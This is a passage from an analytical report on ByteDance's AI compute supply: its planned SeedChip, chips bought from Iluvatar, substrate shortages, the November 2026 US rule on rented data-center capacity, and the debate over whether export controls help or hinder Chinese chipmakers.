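The number of SeedChips needed to match an H200 depends on the work. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, roughly ten times a SeedChip's, so 350,000 SeedChips could do only as much arithmetic as about 35,000 H200s. But a SeedChip with four stacks of HBM3E would have slightly more memory bandwidth than an H200, so it could generate text about as fast for a single user in a long conversation. To process thousands of short prompts at once, ByteDance would need about ten SeedChips to match each H200.

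| Source of computing | Chips | Combined TPP | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeedChip, 2026 target | 100,000 | Up to 160 million | No confirmed production |
| SeedChip, later target | 350,000 | Up to 560 million | No date |
| H200, if ByteDance got a third | 133,000 | 2.1 billion | Deliveries and ByteDance's share |
| Iluvatar CoreX inference chips | At least 50,000 | Unknown | Chip model not reported |
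| Rented Nvidia B200s in Malaysia | 36,000 | 1.3 billion | Reported plan, which now needs a license |

The last row comes from a Wall Street Journal report in March 2026 that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through Aolani Cloud, a company in Southeast Asia. That project would have more than twice the arithmetic capacity of 350,000 SeedChips. SeedChip looks more like a way for ByteDance to move steady, undemanding work off its best processors than a substitute for them.

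### Chinese processors

Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai chip designer, is the clearest example of ByteDance turning to a Chinese supplier. Citing two people, Liu (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post on June 18 that ByteDance had quietly bought tens of thousands of Iluvatar's AI processors at a favorable price. A week later, *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker* (Chen, 2026) described a plan by ByteDance to buy at least 50,000 of Iluvatar's inference chips. The two reports may refer to the same purchase.

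An order of 50,000 chips is half of SeedChip's target for 2026. It also shows that ByteDance could get inference chips in large numbers without designing them, though neither report gives their speed. Liu's sources said ByteDance was talking to several other Chinese chipmakers. Analysts put Biren, MetaX, Moore Threads and Enflame in the same tier, below Huawei and Cambricon.

A chip designed in China may be made elsewhere. Iluvatar's first training processor, announced in 2021, used TSMC's 7-nanometer process and had 24 billion transistors, according to the company. Some Chinese designers could order 7-nanometer chips from TSMC until the November rule took effect. If Iluvatar was one of them, it now faces the same problem as ByteDance and will have to compete for capacity at Chinese foundries.

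Packaging is another bottleneck. A finished processor sits on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that carries signals and power between the dies and the server's main board. Wang (2026), in *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage*, reports that ByteDance, Huawei's chip unit and the processor designer Hygon are competing for substrates. ByteDance is reportedly preparing to spend 100 billion yuan, or $14.9 billion, a year on them by 2030.

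That figure should be treated with caution, because even at $200 per substrate, $14.9 billion would buy almost 75 million a year, more than 200 times the larger SeedChip target. The sum may include other components or purchases on behalf of suppliers. The shortage is more plausible, since several Chinese companies are trying to expand at once. It could also delay the SeedChip if ByteDance moved production to a Chinese foundry, because the chip would still need a substrate.

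The best evidence that ByteDance can use Chinese processors for demanding work came in December 2026, when Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* (2026) reported that the company had completed pre-training of its Seed-OSS models on them. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. It is generally harder than running a finished model because many processors must work closely together for weeks.

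Yicai Global did not name the chips or say how many were used, how long the run took or what it cost. Seed-OSS is a separate family from the models behind Doubao. ByteDance said the experience would prepare it for larger training runs on the next generation of Chinese processors, which suggests that it has not yet moved its biggest runs to Chinese chips. Citic Securities, a Chinese brokerage, expects domestic chips to serve more large models in 2027, but it has an interest in the sector.

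### How the November rule restricts rented computing

Until November 2026, ByteDance could get around many limits on buying chips by renting them. A company in Malaysia could buy Nvidia processors, install them in its own data center and sell ByteDance access over the internet. ByteDance never received the chips, so the headquarters test did not clearly apply to the sale. BIS now takes a stricter view of some past arrangements, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about them "significant but contestable."

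Under the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, anyone supplying advanced AI chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, which is about 760 H200s, or 95 servers with eight processors each. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a data center would reach the threshold with 334 of them. The reported plan for Malaysia was more than 100 times the threshold.

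A provider cannot avoid the threshold by dividing ByteDance's work among several buildings, because BIS adds together data centers that share resources and balance their workloads as a single system. A provider that buys chips for a European customer also needs a license to switch them to ByteDance later. This rule applies to whoever has the chips when their use changes, even if they had no part in the original sale.

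Providers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to obtain licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications case by case, so ByteDance may keep some of its rented capacity. But its suppliers now have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls, which gives governments such as Malaysia's a reason to monitor these data centers themselves.

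The exemption for commercial recommender systems is valuable to ByteDance because TikTok and its other main products depend on them. ByteDance can still rent large amounts of computing for recommender systems, while computing for Doubao counts toward the threshold. The operator of a data center used for both would have to keep the two kinds of work separate and be able to show that they were.

The exemption may also help Doubao indirectly. If ByteDance moves TikTok's recommendations to rented chips abroad, it can use the processors it already owns for other work. Doubao would benefit only from processors that are suitable for language models and located where ByteDance can use them. ByteDance also could not move all of its recommendation work abroad, because Douyin's Chinese user data cannot easily leave China.

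For everything else, the restriction makes ByteDance's own chip more valuable. Once SeedChips were running in a Beijing data center, ByteDance would not depend on a foreign data center owner's license or on Nvidia's allocation of H200s. In February 2026, the chip would mainly have saved money and diversified ByteDance's supply. Since November, it would also have replaced some of the rented capacity that ByteDance may lose. But under the same rule, Samsung can no longer supply the chip without a license, so most of the demand is likely to go to Chinese processors.

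### Would blocking the order slow Chinese AI?

Supporters of the controls argue that a Chinese company that loses access to Samsung cannot easily replace it. SMIC, China's largest foundry, cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that Samsung uses for its newest processes, so it makes advanced chips on older equipment, with more steps and more defects. Chris McGuire, a former US official, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

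Opponents of the controls reply that each blocked order gives a Chinese supplier a customer. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had encouraged Chinese competitors. Huang had an obvious commercial interest, but orders do help a foundry improve. It raises its yield by making many chips and studying the defects, and it can finance new equipment more easily if it has committed buyers. ByteDance, with an AI budget of 200 billion yuan, would be a very good buyer.

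SMIC's growth does little to support the opponents. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that SMIC narrowed the gap with Samsung in the second quarter. SMIC's revenue rose 20% to more than $3 billion, while Samsung's grew 1.8%, leaving SMIC with 5.4% of the market and Samsung with 5.9%. 金融界 explains that SMIC's increase came from stockpiling by makers of PCs and other consumer products, from supporting chips for AI and networking equipment, and from flash memory, so it is poor evidence that export controls on AI processors made SMIC grow.

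In the short run, the control's effect depends on whether Chinese factories have spare capacity. If they did, SMIC could make SeedChip instead of Samsung, and the control would mostly move revenue from South Korea to China. The available evidence points to shortages. Four Chinese AI chip companies raised their prices in September, substrates are scarce, and CXMT discards most of the HBM3E it makes. Making SeedChip in China would therefore use wafers and memory needed for another Chinese processor, leaving China with less total computing power than if Samsung had made the chip.

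Over several years, shortages favor the opponents, because high prices pay for expansion. But much of that expansion would happen anyway. As Liu notes, Beijing is pushing companies to use domestic semiconductors, and ByteDance bought its Iluvatar chips five months before BIS closed the packaging routes. Permitting the SeedChip order would not have ended that policy. The order was also too small to matter much to SMIC, since even the largest version in the wafer table equals about a tenth of SMIC's quarterly revenue. The November rule could have a larger effect because it closed Samsung and TSMC to many Chinese designers at once.

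The controls may help Chinese suppliers most in software. Companies have often preferred Nvidia because their programs already run well on its chips. ByteDance has now had to make a full pre-training run work on Chinese hardware. DeepSeek has rewritten some of its code for Huawei's Ascend 950, and one operation reached 98.5% of the chip's theoretical peak during prefill. That result is weak evidence of how a whole service would perform, but engineers will not have to start from scratch for the next model. Even if Washington later relaxed the controls, these companies would find it easier to keep buying Chinese chips.

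ByteDance's own designers could add to this effect. A chip made on SMIC's older process would use more electricity, but in practice the designers would no longer have to keep its TPP below 1,600, because BIS has little power to enforce its limits on a sale between two Chinese companies. ByteDance could then get a faster SeedChip than the version Samsung was allowed to ship, if SMIC could make enough.
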